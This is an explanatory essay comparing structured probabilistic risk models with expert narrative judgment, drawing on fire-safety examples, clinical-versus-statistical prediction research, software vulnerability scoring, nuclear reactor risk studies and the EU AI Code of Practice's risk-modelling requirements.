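# Structured risk models and expert narrative: which judges the risks of new technologies better

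## The two methods and how to tell which is better

Risk assessment means working out how an activity or technology could cause harm, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. For car travel or a common surgical operation, the work is mostly statistical, because thousands of past cases supply a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a comparable group. A new kind of reactor, a spacecraft on its first flights or a newly released AI system has had few or no accidents. Someone still has to decide whether to license, insure or sell it, based on a judgment about events that nobody has yet seen.

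Assessors judge the risks of a new technology in two broad ways. Some build a structured risk model, which is an explicit set of scenarios, factors and rules for combining them, usually with probabilities, and use it to compute a risk estimate. A scenario is one specified path from a starting event to a harm. Others write an expert narrative, a reasoned account in words of how harm could arise and how likely it is, with no explicit rule for combining the parts. For example, a fire officer might walk round a building and then write two pages about what worries her. People who prefer models object that nobody can tell how she got from her observations to the word "unlikely". People who prefer narratives answer that many of the numbers in a model are also guesses, and that readers trust them too much because they are part of a calculation.

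With either method, an assessor has to answer the same three questions: what can go wrong, how probable that is, and what harm would follow. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines risk as the answers to these questions taken together. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick first put the definition in this form in 1981, and the Commission has used it ever since. The answer to "what can go wrong" is a description in words, and Siu and colleagues count such descriptions among the most important results of an assessment. They also note that many specialists shorten the definition to probability times consequence, added up over all scenarios. That single figure is easy to compare with a numerical safety goal, but it doesn't distinguish frequent minor harm from a rare disaster.

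Pure examples of either method are uncommon. Every number in a model rests on somebody's account of how the machine works, and most good narratives contain a few figures. The US nuclear regulator relies heavily on probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), an engineering method that lists accident sequences, estimates the frequency of each and adds them up. But it weighs the results together with safety margins, layers of backup protection, monitoring and compliance with existing rules. Intelligence agencies often use structured analytic techniques, step-by-step procedures for organising evidence and hypotheses, often without probabilities. The UK's National Risk Register scores threats as different as pandemics and cyber attacks on standard scales of likelihood and impact. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power,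 aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five use probabilities alongside deterministic requirements, which are fixed criteria that a system must meet in fixed scenarios. In practice, an assessor chooses how much of the judgment to make explicit, and at which steps.

### One risk, as a model and as a narrative

An invented example shows what the explicit version involves. A hospital wants to install a new type of large battery in its basement. The maker has sold only a few, and none has caught fire. The assessor is particularly worried about a scenario in which a cell overheats and starts a fire, the sprinklers fail to put it out, and the fire spreads from the battery room to the wards above.

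An event tree is a diagram that traces what can follow from a starting event. Here the starting event is the overheating, which the assessor expects 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years. The sprinklers fail in one in ten such fires, and when they fail, the fire spreads beyond the room one time in four. The assessor multiplies the numbers along each branch to get the frequency of each outcome, and can attach a cost to each outcome.

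| How the fire ends | Calculation | Times per year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinklers put it out | 0.02 × 0.9 | 0.018 | €50,000 |
| It burns out inside the room | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.75 | 0.0015 | €2 million |
| It reaches the wards | 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.25 | 0.0005 | €40 million |

The three frequencies add up to 0.02 because every fire ends in one of the three outcomes. A fire reaches the wards once in 2,000 years. Multiplying each frequency by its cost and adding the results gives €23,900 a year. A hospital that lost €23,900 every year to broken windows would have the same "risk" under the shortened definition, although no hospital manager would see the two as equivalent.

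The one-in-ten figure for the sprinklers can come from a fault tree, a diagram that shows which combinations of failures can cause a given failure. The sprinklers fail if the smoke detector misses the fire, which happens 6% of the time, or if the main pump and the backup pump both fail. Each pump fails 20% of the time, so both fail in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases. The chance of at least one of these two problems is 1 − (0.94 × 0.96), or just under 10%.

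That calculation is wrong for this hospital, because multiplying 0.2 by 0.2 is correct only if the pumps fail independently, and both run off the mains. A Bayesian network can account for the connection. It is a diagram of uncertain quantities linked by conditional probabilities, from which the assessor computes the probability of an outcome. The assessor adds the mains supply to the diagram, with an arrow to each pump. Say the power is off during one fire in ten, perhaps because the fault that overheated the cell also tripped the supply. Both pumps stop when the power is off, and each fails one time in nine when it is on. Each pump still fails 20% of the time overall, but the chance that both fail is now 0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)², or 11%, compared with 4% in the fault tree. The sprinklers therefore fail in 16% of fires, and a fire reaches the wards about once in 1,200 years. The assessor can also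 use the network to work back from an outcome to its likely cause. If the sprinklers have failed, the probability that the power was off is 0.1 divided by 0.164, or 61%, so an investigator would do well to check the supply first.

All three diagrams require decomposition, which means splitting one probability question into smaller ones and combining the answers. The answers to the smaller questions may come from test records, as they might for pumps. Where no records exist, they come from elicitation, a set procedure for getting probability estimates from experts.

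A fire engineer might describe the same danger like this:

> Overheating in batteries of this type is uncommon, and the sprinklers should deal with most fires. The main concern is that both pumps depend on the mains, because a fault that starts a fire could also cut the power. Smoke would then rise through the stairwell next to the battery room. A fire is unlikely to reach patients, but the consequences would be grave, so one pump should have its own power supply before the battery is installed.

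The engineer noticed the shared supply without a diagram, and also the stairwell, which appears in the model only as an unexplained one-in-four chance. But "unlikely" could mean one chance in ten or one in ten thousand, so two readers of the note could form very different ideas of the danger.

The model also has problems. The calculation gives 0.000822 fires a year, but the one in four was a guess, so reporting that figure would be false precision, which means stating a result more exactly than the evidence allows. A larger problem is that neither the model nor the note mentions flooding. Water in the basement could short-circuit the battery and disable both pumps at once. If that led to a fire on the wards once in 500 years, it would more than double the calculated risk, and better data on the pumps would not reveal it. Omitted risk is the part of the true risk that comes from paths the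 model leaves out or badly underrates. Narratives have gaps too, though a reader may be quicker to suspect a gap in two paragraphs of prose than in a completed calculation.

### What "better" can mean

The claim that one method outperforms the other can mean several different things, and a method can do well in one sense but badly in another.

An assessor is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about one in five of the events given a 20% chance occurs. The usual measure of probability forecasts is the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose ten hospitals install the battery and two of them have a sprinkler fault in the first year. An assessor who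 gave each hospital a 20% chance was perfectly calibrated and scores (2 × 0.8² + 8 × 0.2²) / 10 = 0.16, but these forecasts gave inspectors no help in choosing which hospitals to visit. A colleague gave 60% to three hospitals and 5% to the other seven, and both faults occurred among the three. The colleague scores (2 × 0.4² + 0.6² + 7 × 0.05²) / 10 = 0.07, which is much better, because the Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to tell likely cases from unlikely ones.

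Sometimes only the order of the risks matters. A hospital that can afford one repair this year needs to know whether to fix the flood drains, the pumps or the stairwell door. A method whose probabilities are all ten times too high would fail any calibration test but still rank the three correctly.

The methods can also be compared by whether they lead to better decisions. In the battery example, the model and the narrative both pointed to a separate supply for one pump, so the extra work on the network seems not to have changed the decision. That work becomes useful once the builder quotes a price. A separate supply roughly halves the frequency of ward fires, and at €40 million a fire that saves about €17,000 a year. The finance director can compare this saving with the quote, but she can't compare "unlikely, but grave" with a price. Touzet and colleagues argue more generally that scenarios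 without estimates cannot support real trade-offs. A model's structure can also be useful when nobody trusts its estimate of the total risk. For instance, reactor risk studies showed how much of the danger came from a complete loss of alternating current, which prompted the 1988 US rule that plants must be able to withstand such a loss for a set time.

Finally, the methods differ in how easily outsiders can check the work. A sceptic who thinks the fire would escape the room half the time can change the model's one in four to one in two, which doubles the estimate. But if the sceptic disagrees with what the engineer's narrative says about the stairwell, they can't tell how much the engineer's conclusion of "unlikely" depended on it. The structured model's advantage shrinks as models grow, because few outsiders have time to go through thousands of entries.

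Few studies have given two teams the same technology and evidence, asked one for a model and the other for a narrative, and checked which was right. Severe accidents are so rare that waiting for the outcome hardly helps anyway. After a year without a ward fire, an assessor who put the chance at one in 2,000 and another who put it at one in 1,200 would have Brier scores less than a millionth apart. Even with a thousand batteries in service, it would take decades to find out which estimate was closer. An assessor who wrote "unlikely" cannot be scored until someone turns the word into a number.

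Most of the evidence is therefore indirect. Researchers compare old risk estimates with the accidents that followed, run forecasting experiments on questions that resolve within months, or study whether analysts who follow a fixed procedure reason better than those who do not. The history of whole industries is weaker evidence than it looks. Touzet and colleagues credit risk modelling with part of the large safety gains in nuclear power and aviation, but both industries also changed their equipment, training and inspections over the same decades, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from modelling.

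### Why the question matters for AI

General-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, have little history of the severe accidents that people most fear from them. Unlike the battery, they also have no parts list. Touzet and colleagues note that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's internal logic, because it came from training on data and no engineer designed it piece by piece. They found that most public attempts to estimate AI risk only measured what a model can do. That measurement is one input to a risk estimate, which also requires some account of who would use the ability, against whom and with what result. For misuse, the missing quantity is usually uplift, which is how much using an AI model increases the frequency, success or damage of an attacker's attacks. Researchers have tried to estimate uplift in published models of AI-assisted cyber attacks.

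In the European Union, the choice of method now has legal consequences. The AI Act requires companies that provide the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, including chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of human control. Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code published on 10 July 2025, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the underlying rules since 2 August 2026, according to the notice *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For models already on the market when the rules first applied in August 2025, enforcement starts in August 2027,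 according to the Maltese regulator IDPC in *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover, but the Commission prefers to start with technical talks with providers, according to its answer on *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

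The demands are in the chapter that Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted for the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Under Measure 2.2, signatories must develop scenarios for each systemic risk they have identified, "appropriate" in both number and level of detail. Under Measure 3.3, they must build on those scenarios with "at least state-of-the-art risk modelling methods". The glossary defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways by which a risk might materialise, and the state of the art as going beyond best practice. Neither definition prescribes event trees, Bayesian networks or any other technique.

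Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm, which "may be quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative". The examples range from a percentage range paired with a sum in euros to the single word "moderate". A provider must therefore set out its pathways in some structured form, but the Code allows it to rate them with either a computed probability or an expert's verbal rating, and favours neither. When the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that takes into account, among other things, the "historical accuracy of similar assessments" (Measure 4.1).

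## First check: is there a record of outcomes to learn from?

An assessor choosing between a model and a narrative should first find out whether anyone has recorded how similar cases turned out. Where such records exist, simple formulas usually predict at least as well as experts, and often better. In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and basic statistical rules predicted the same things, such as academic success, recidivism or violence. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the rules were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

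In 2000, Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons. No more than 5% of them favoured the clinician, according to Meehl's later preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, though many studies ended in a near tie. This advantage doesn't hold everywhere, but *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (2015) found that rules for diagnosing disease were rarely better than doctors' judgment. The method that ruled out disease in more people generally also missed more cases.

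### Why crude formulas do so well

The usual way to build a formula is to calculate the weights that would have best predicted the outcomes of past cases. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that much cruder formulas also work. One of his examples was graduate admissions at the University of Oregon, where the aim was to predict how staff would later rate each student. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ones, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. A formula with fitted weights for test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of the student's previous college reached 0.38. When Dawes put the three variables on a common scale and gave them equal weight, the correlation was 0.48.

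Equal weights can beat even an expert who knows which variables matter most, as an invented example shows. A fire inspector has time to visit two of five hospitals and wants to find the sprinkler systems most likely to fail. Each hospital is scored from 1 to 5 on three warning signs. Corrosion accounts for half of the tendency to fail, pump age for 30% and missed services for 20%. The inspector knows these weights perfectly but applies them inconsistently. She rates one hospital, Burford, a point too low after a quiet week, and another, Corley, a point too high because she attended a bad fire the night before. A clerk who knows nothing about the weights adds up the three scores for each hospital.

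| Hospital | Corrosion | Pump age | Missed services | True tendency to fail | Inspector's rating | Clerk's sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 13 |
| Burford | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3.9 | 2.9 | 12 |
| Corley | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Denham | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 8 |
| Elston | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 4 |

The clerk correctly picks Ashby and Burford, while the inspector picks Ashby and Corley. The clerk's weights are wrong, but this makes little difference here because the warning signs mostly rise and fall together. The wrong weights would matter at a hospital with severe corrosion (5), new pumps (1) and a perfect service record (1). Its true figure would be 3.0, above Denham's 2.5, but the clerk's sum of 7 would put it below Denham.

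Real judges are inconsistent too. Kahneman and Klein note that people who see the same case twice often reach different conclusions. To find out how much this matters, researchers estimated from each judge's past answers how much weight the judge gave each variable, then applied those weights mechanically. This produced a copy of the judge without the day-to-day variation. The table shows the average correlation with the true outcome in four of the studies that Dawes compared.

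| Prediction | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings in Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

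The copies predicted better than the judges every time. For the psychiatric study, Kahneman and Klein think the only plausible explanation is that inconsistency seriously harms human judgment. But Dawes also tried random weights, making sure only that each variable counted in the right direction, and they did about as well as the copies or better. So the judges' sense of which variables mattered most seems to have added very little. The judges knew which variables to look at and in which direction each counted, and the formula added them up.

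Dawes found the same division of labour in a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease. Doctors scored features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relationship to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their scores predicted survival. In the psychiatric study, only 5 of the 29 clinicians beat equal weights and none beat the fitted formula, which counts against the objection Dawes often heard that better experts would have beaten the formulas.

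Fitting the weights is worthwhile only with plenty of data. Dawes put the requirement at 15 or 20 past cases for each variable, because weights fitted to a smaller sample partly reflect chance patterns in it. Fitted weights predicted much better than equal weights in the psychiatric study, which had 861 patients and 11 variables, but equal weights predicted better in the Illinois studies, which had 90 students and 10 variables.

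### When an expert's intuition deserves trust

Some experts are very good at forecasting, unlike Meehl's clinicians. Kahneman and Klein describe a 1993 study by Crandall and Getchell-Reiter of nurses in neonatal intensive care, who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't explain how at first, but researchers went through specific cases with them and found a set of cues, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The researchers later used these cues to train new nurses. Klein had spent much of his career looking for ways to make more use of such intuition, and Kahneman much of his documenting its errors. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper, but found that they mostly agreed.

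They agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer reliable cues, and enough practice and feedback for the expert to learn them. A nurse sees many sick infants and soon finds out which of them were infected. Stock pickers get plenty of feedback but have few reliable cues, because prices already reflect what the public knows. Long-range political forecasters have neither, and in Philip Tetlock's research they did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that there has been a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions. Diagnostic rules may also struggle to beat doctors because doctors often learn fairly quickly whether a diagnosis was right.

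Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and did not wash his hands in between, so he was infecting them. Safety regulators face a milder version of this problem, because if they close a plant that looks dangerous, they never find out whether it would have failed.

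An expert's confidence doesn't show that a judgment is sound, because a mistaken intuition can feel exactly like a skilled one. General seniority doesn't show it either, since most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others. Kahneman and Klein give the example of experienced firefighters who had no chance to learn about fires in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its supports. For the new hospital battery, a fire engineer's view of how smoke will behave in the stairwell deserves a good deal of trust, because smoke has behaved the same way in hundreds of earlier fires, but her view of how often the new cells overheat deserves much less. A reader of an expert narrative should therefore ask what experience supports each claim, not just how experienced the author is.

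### Software flaws: a formula with outcome data and one without

Computer security offers a large test of what outcome data adds. Companies learn of far more flaws in their software than they can repair, so they need to know which ones attackers will use. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on features such as how an attacker can reach the flaw and what damage would follow. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit the flaw in the next 30 days. Both are formulas, but experts chose the weights in CVSS, while EPSS's developers fitted its weights to records of real attacks.

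Effort is the share of all flaws that a strategy selects for fixing, coverage is the share of exploited flaws that it selects, and efficiency is the share of its selected flaws that attackers exploit. *Introducing EPSS v4* (2025), published by Empirical Security, which develops EPSS, compared a common CVSS strategy with EPSS at roughly the same coverage.

| Strategy | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
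|---|---|---|---|
| Fix every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more | 50.7% | 74.6% | about 6% |
| Fix the flaws with the highest EPSS scores | 6% | roughly the same | 47% |

That is about 121,000 repairs under CVSS and 14,000 under EPSS, out of about 239,000 scored flaws. Roytman and Jacobs's *Predictive Vulnerability Scoring System* (2019) had already found a weak result for CVSS, putting the efficiency of the same strategy at 5–7%. The latest version of EPSS, released on 15 June 2026, should do better than its predecessor. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that version 5 scores 0.633 for how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest, compared with 0.514 for version 4 on the same data and about 0.025 for random guessing. The announcement gives no new figures for coverage and efficiency.

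These are the developer's own tests, and they include old flaws that attackers have used for years, which are presumably the easiest to predict. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) set version 4 a harder task. It took 38,368 flaws published between March and December 2025 and selected the top 5% by each system's scores 30 days after publication. It excluded flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had already listed as exploited. Over the following 180 days, CISA added 40 of the remaining flaws to its list. The EPSS selection contained 16 of them and the CVSS selection 5.

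For flaws published in the first three months of 2026, EPSS caught 3 of 11 and CVSS caught 4. Many flaws tied at a CVSS score of 9.8, so breaking ties differently could have changed the CVSS count to anything from 1 to 5. In both periods, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither selection. EPSS still looks like the better guide overall, but its advantage is much less certain for flaws with little history.

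Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, are harsher. They looked at monthly EPSS scores from May 2021 to December 2024 for 1,226 flaws on CISA's list. Before CISA listed them, only 19.9% had ever scored 0.5 or more, and 22.4% had no score. The missing scores are a failure for anyone who relies on the system. The 0.5 threshold is a less fair test. Only about one in 1,000 of the new flaws in Martinuz and Ceravolo's 2025 sample later joined the list, so a score of 0.1 would already be a strong warning.

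Koscinski and colleagues also found that CVSS gave high scores to 12 of 13 exploited Microsoft flaws, but also to more than half of the other flaws. They point out that outsiders can't easily check EPSS because its data and code are not public. Many companies use CVSS as a forecast, though its designers meant it to describe severity.

### What is left when there are no outcomes

EPSS's developers have evidence of attacks on about 12,000 different flaws every month. They learn within weeks which predictions were right, and attackers' habits change slowly enough for last month's data to be useful next month. Even so, version 3 lost a little accuracy over two years. A new reactor design or AI model has no comparable set of past cases. AI developers have many benchmark scores but hardly any severe accidents to compare them with, and each new model may behave differently from the last. Under these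 conditions, nobody can fit weights or discover that a factor the experts thought important makes no difference.

A fixed rule can still make judgments consistent without outcome data. Dawes describes how Hammond and Adelman used one in 1974, when Denver was arguing over which bullets its police should carry. Policymakers said they cared about a bullet's power to stop an attacker, the risk of serious injury and the risk to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on these points without deciding which was best. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman made them equal. The rule led to a bullet that the experts rated as better at stopping attackers and less likely to injure than the one in use, and the city council adopted it. The evidence that it was better came from the experts' ratings, not from later shootings, but both sides could see how it was chosen.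 An AI company could similarly fix its warning signs and the rule for combining them before it tests a model, and use the same rule for every release.

Such a rule can rank several hospitals, bullets or AI models, but it can't estimate how likely an accident is. The clerk's sum of 13 for Ashby could correspond to a 2% or a 40% chance of failure, and only records of actual failures could show which. A ranking is little help to a regulator deciding whether a single new reactor is safe enough.

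Adding up scores also works best when each factor matters about the same amount regardless of the others, which is often not true of safety equipment. In the battery room, a second pump helps much more if it has its own power supply than if both pumps run off the mains. No single weight for "number of pumps" can be right in both cases, so the assessor has to work out how the failures combine.

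## Adding up accident sequences: nuclear power

Reactor engineers have spent half a century working out how failures combine. Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency from past cases with much confidence, but pumps, valves and diesel generators fail fairly often, and plant operators record these failures. A probabilistic risk assessment uses those records to estimate how often a chain of such failures would wreck a reactor. The failure rates for the parts can therefore be reliable even when nobody has seen the accident itself, but analysts still have to list the possible accidents and describe how the parts interact.

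### From a power cut to a damaged core

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, because fragments of split uranium atoms continue to decay. Unless something removes this heat, the cooling water boils away and the fuel eventually melts. The assessor therefore lists the events that could interrupt cooling, such as a burst pipe, a power cut, a fire or an earthquake. An event tree for each one shows which safety systems have to work next, and a fault tree for each system shows how it could fail.

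Analysts then need numbers. For equipment, they usually start with failure rates from many plants and adjust them to fit the record of the plant they are assessing. They have less data on operators' mistakes and the strength of structures, so they rely more on expert judgment for those.

Suppose a plant loses its outside power once in 20 years (all figures here are invented). It has two diesel generators, and each independently fails 2% of the time, so both fail in 0.04% of power cuts. A shared cause, such as a bad delivery of diesel, disables both in another 0.16%. In total, the plant loses both generators in 0.2% of power cuts, or one in 500. In nine out of ten of these blackouts, the crew restores some power before the reactor fuel overheats. The sequence therefore damages the core 0.05 × 0.002 × 0.1 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years. An analyst who left out the shared cause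 would have estimated once in 500,000 years.

A real model contains thousands of such sequences. Their frequencies add up to the core damage frequency, which is the expected number of accidents per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year) in which the fuel overheats badly enough to endanger the public if its radioactivity escaped. An assessor can then estimate how much radioactivity would escape from the building and how many people it would harm. Many published figures cover only core damage, so readers can infer little from them about how many deaths to expect.

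### The first full study and its critics

Before the 1970s, US regulators had no such total. They chose a set of severe accidents, including the rupture of a large cooling pipe, and required designers to show that a plant could cope with each of them. To do this, they had to separate "credible" accidents from those too unlikely to design against. According to Siu and colleagues, Farmer proposed in 1967 to remove this distinction by estimating the probabilities of the whole range of accidents.

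The US Atomic Energy Commission decided to try this in 1972. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, earlier estimates of accident probabilities had been highly inconsistent, and one official, Hanauer, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work, which took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. By the time it was finished, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had taken over as regulator.

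The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. For the 100 reactors that the country expected to have by about 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance each year. Rasmussen's team also calculated that an accident at any of those reactors would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, roughly as often as they expected a meteor to. The comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, not later cancers.

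The study's account of where the danger lay was more useful than its meteor comparison. Engineers had concentrated on the rupture of a large pipe, but Rasmussen's team found that small breaks could matter more because they were more likely. Human error and shared causes of failure were also important, as was some equipment that the industry had not classed as safety equipment, such as the auxiliary pumps that feed water to the steam generators.

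Critics attacked the study's calculations, its risk comparisons and its handling of outside comments. After letters of concern from Congressman Morris Udall, the NRC set up a seven-member review group with a wide range of views on nuclear safety. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, concluded that event trees and fault trees were a sound method and that the regulator should use them more. They couldn't tell whether the estimate of 1 in 20,000 was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. The study had too little data, used some incorrect statistical methods and dealt poorly with shared causes of failure.

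The reviewers also disagreed with the study about omissions. Rasmussen's team had admitted that nobody could prove the list of accidents complete, but thought their systematic search made an important gap unlikely. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little risk as the study claimed. They also found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it, which removed one of a model's main advantages over prose. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted the method could ever give much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than experience alone could show.

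The industry accepted part of this criticism. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which drew on earlier reviews by the Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that the study's error range was too narrow by a factor of 13, but argued that the average estimate was probably 12 times too high. Both reviews therefore found that the study overstated its precision, but they disagreed about whether anyone could tell if its estimate was too high or too low.

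On 18 January 1979, the NRC's chairman sent Congress a statement accepting the Lewis group's findings (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff that they could still use such models to compare designs or rank accident sequences, but should not rely on absolute probabilities without adequate data.

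### Three Mile Island

By late February 1979, US commercial reactors had run for about 440 reactor-years, according to *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie* (1979). A month later, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and the core was badly damaged.

If the true rate was 1 in 20,000, the chance of at least one such accident in 440 reactor-years was about 2%. The study had allowed for its probabilities being five times too low, which would raise the chance to about 10%. The longer record is a fairer test of the estimate, because stopping the count just after an accident makes almost any estimate look bad.

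The accident fitted the study's ranking of dangers much better. It began with a minor disturbance, continued as a small loss of coolant and became serious through human error. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and rules gave too little attention to these three contributors, which the study had identified as important. This is probably the best single piece of evidence that a structured model can improve on the judgment of experienced engineers. But it is only one accident, and the model did not help much until somebody acted on its results.

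Before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had treated operators' ability to improvise as a reason the study might overstate the risk, because improvisation had helped during a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. At Three Mile Island, the operators made things worse by turning down equipment that was working properly. A fault tree that covers only whether the crew carries out a required task has no branch for this kind of error.

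The older approach deserves some credit too. Designers had put reactors inside heavy containment buildings long before anyone could estimate the probability of needing them, and the building at Three Mile Island kept in nearly all the radioactivity. Siu and colleagues list an estimated iodine-131 release from Three Mile Island that is more than 200,000 times smaller than the release from Fukushima in 2011.

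Later models covered more kinds of accident. The Browns Ferry fire revealed a gap in the modelling of fires. The 1975 study gave that fire only a cursory analysis, but analysts soon built detailed fire models for the Zion and Indian Point plants. Around 1990, further modelling revealed another gap, when a French study found that core damage could sometimes be as likely while a reactor was shut down as at full power. The NRC then commissioned its own studies of shutdown risk.

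### Predictions against the record

Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 US reactors, which range from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. The median is 1 in 20,000, the same as the 1975 figure. This match is mostly a coincidence, because the 1975 study did not quantify core damage from fires, internal floods or earthquakes, and the newer estimates include all three.

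Estimates from worldwide accident counts are higher, at between 1×10⁻⁴ and 2×10⁻³ per reactor-year, or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 500. The method is simply to divide the number of accidents by the number of reactor-years, but researchers disagree about what to count. These are some of the estimates that Siu and colleagues compare:

| Reactors included | Accidents counted | Reactor-years | Estimated frequency |
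|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling-water reactors with the same broad types of containment as Fukushima | 3 (each damaged Fukushima reactor) | 1,900 | 1 in 500 |
| All power reactors, with a broad definition of accident | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,250 |
| All power reactors, without the doubtful cases | 6 | 15,400 | 1 in 2,500 |

Another estimate, based on counting Fukushima as a single accident alongside Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, is about 1 in 5,000. The highest figure in the table is almost bound to be high because it comes from a group of reactors chosen after three of them had melted down.

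Small numbers of accidents are a weak test of the models, even though the gap between the models and the record looks large. At a rate of 5×10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the 3,840 reactor-years of US operation should produce 3,840 × 0.00005 = 0.192 accidents on average. If accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, the chance of having none is e^(−0.192), or about 83%, and the chance of at least one is about 17%. The US has had one, Three Mile Island, but an event with a 17% chance is not enough evidence to reject a model.

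The US record does not confirm the models either. Siu and colleagues calculate that the record alone is compatible with rates from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,250. A plant owner's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction without the national record making the error obvious.

The same calculation can be done for the world's reactors, with an expected 0.77 accidents in 15,400 reactor-years:

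| Record | Accidents counted | Chance of at least this many at 1 in 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1: Three Mile Island | 17% |
| World, with Fukushima as one accident | 3 | 4% |
| World, with each damaged reactor counted | 5 | 0.1% |
| World, also counting Fermi 1 | 6 | 0.02% |

Some fuel melted in 1966 at Fermi 1, a US demonstration reactor. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) excludes this accident because experimental and demonstration reactors differ too much from commercial ones. It also excludes minor fuel melting, such as a 1980 accident at Saint-Laurent in France that affected one of more than 1,000 fuel channels. That leaves five damaged commercial reactors, three of them at Fukushima.

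It makes more sense to count Fukushima once in this calculation, because the formula assumes independent accidents and a single tsunami disabled all three reactors. On that count, the worldwide record fits poorly with an estimate of 1 in 20,000 but does not rule it out. The loss of three reactors also matters for judging risk models, because a model that treats neighbouring reactors as independent would badly underestimate the chance of losing three at once.

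The NRC's main reply is that worldwide averages rest on the assumption that all plants are alike, which statisticians call exchangeability. When a member of the public used global accident counts to challenge the licence renewal of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC's staff answered that such counts don't account for differences in design, procedures and regulation, or for changes plants have made since past accidents. Chernobyl was a Soviet design with no US equivalent. Even among US boiling-water reactors, the estimates that Siu and colleagues collected differ by a factor of about 20.

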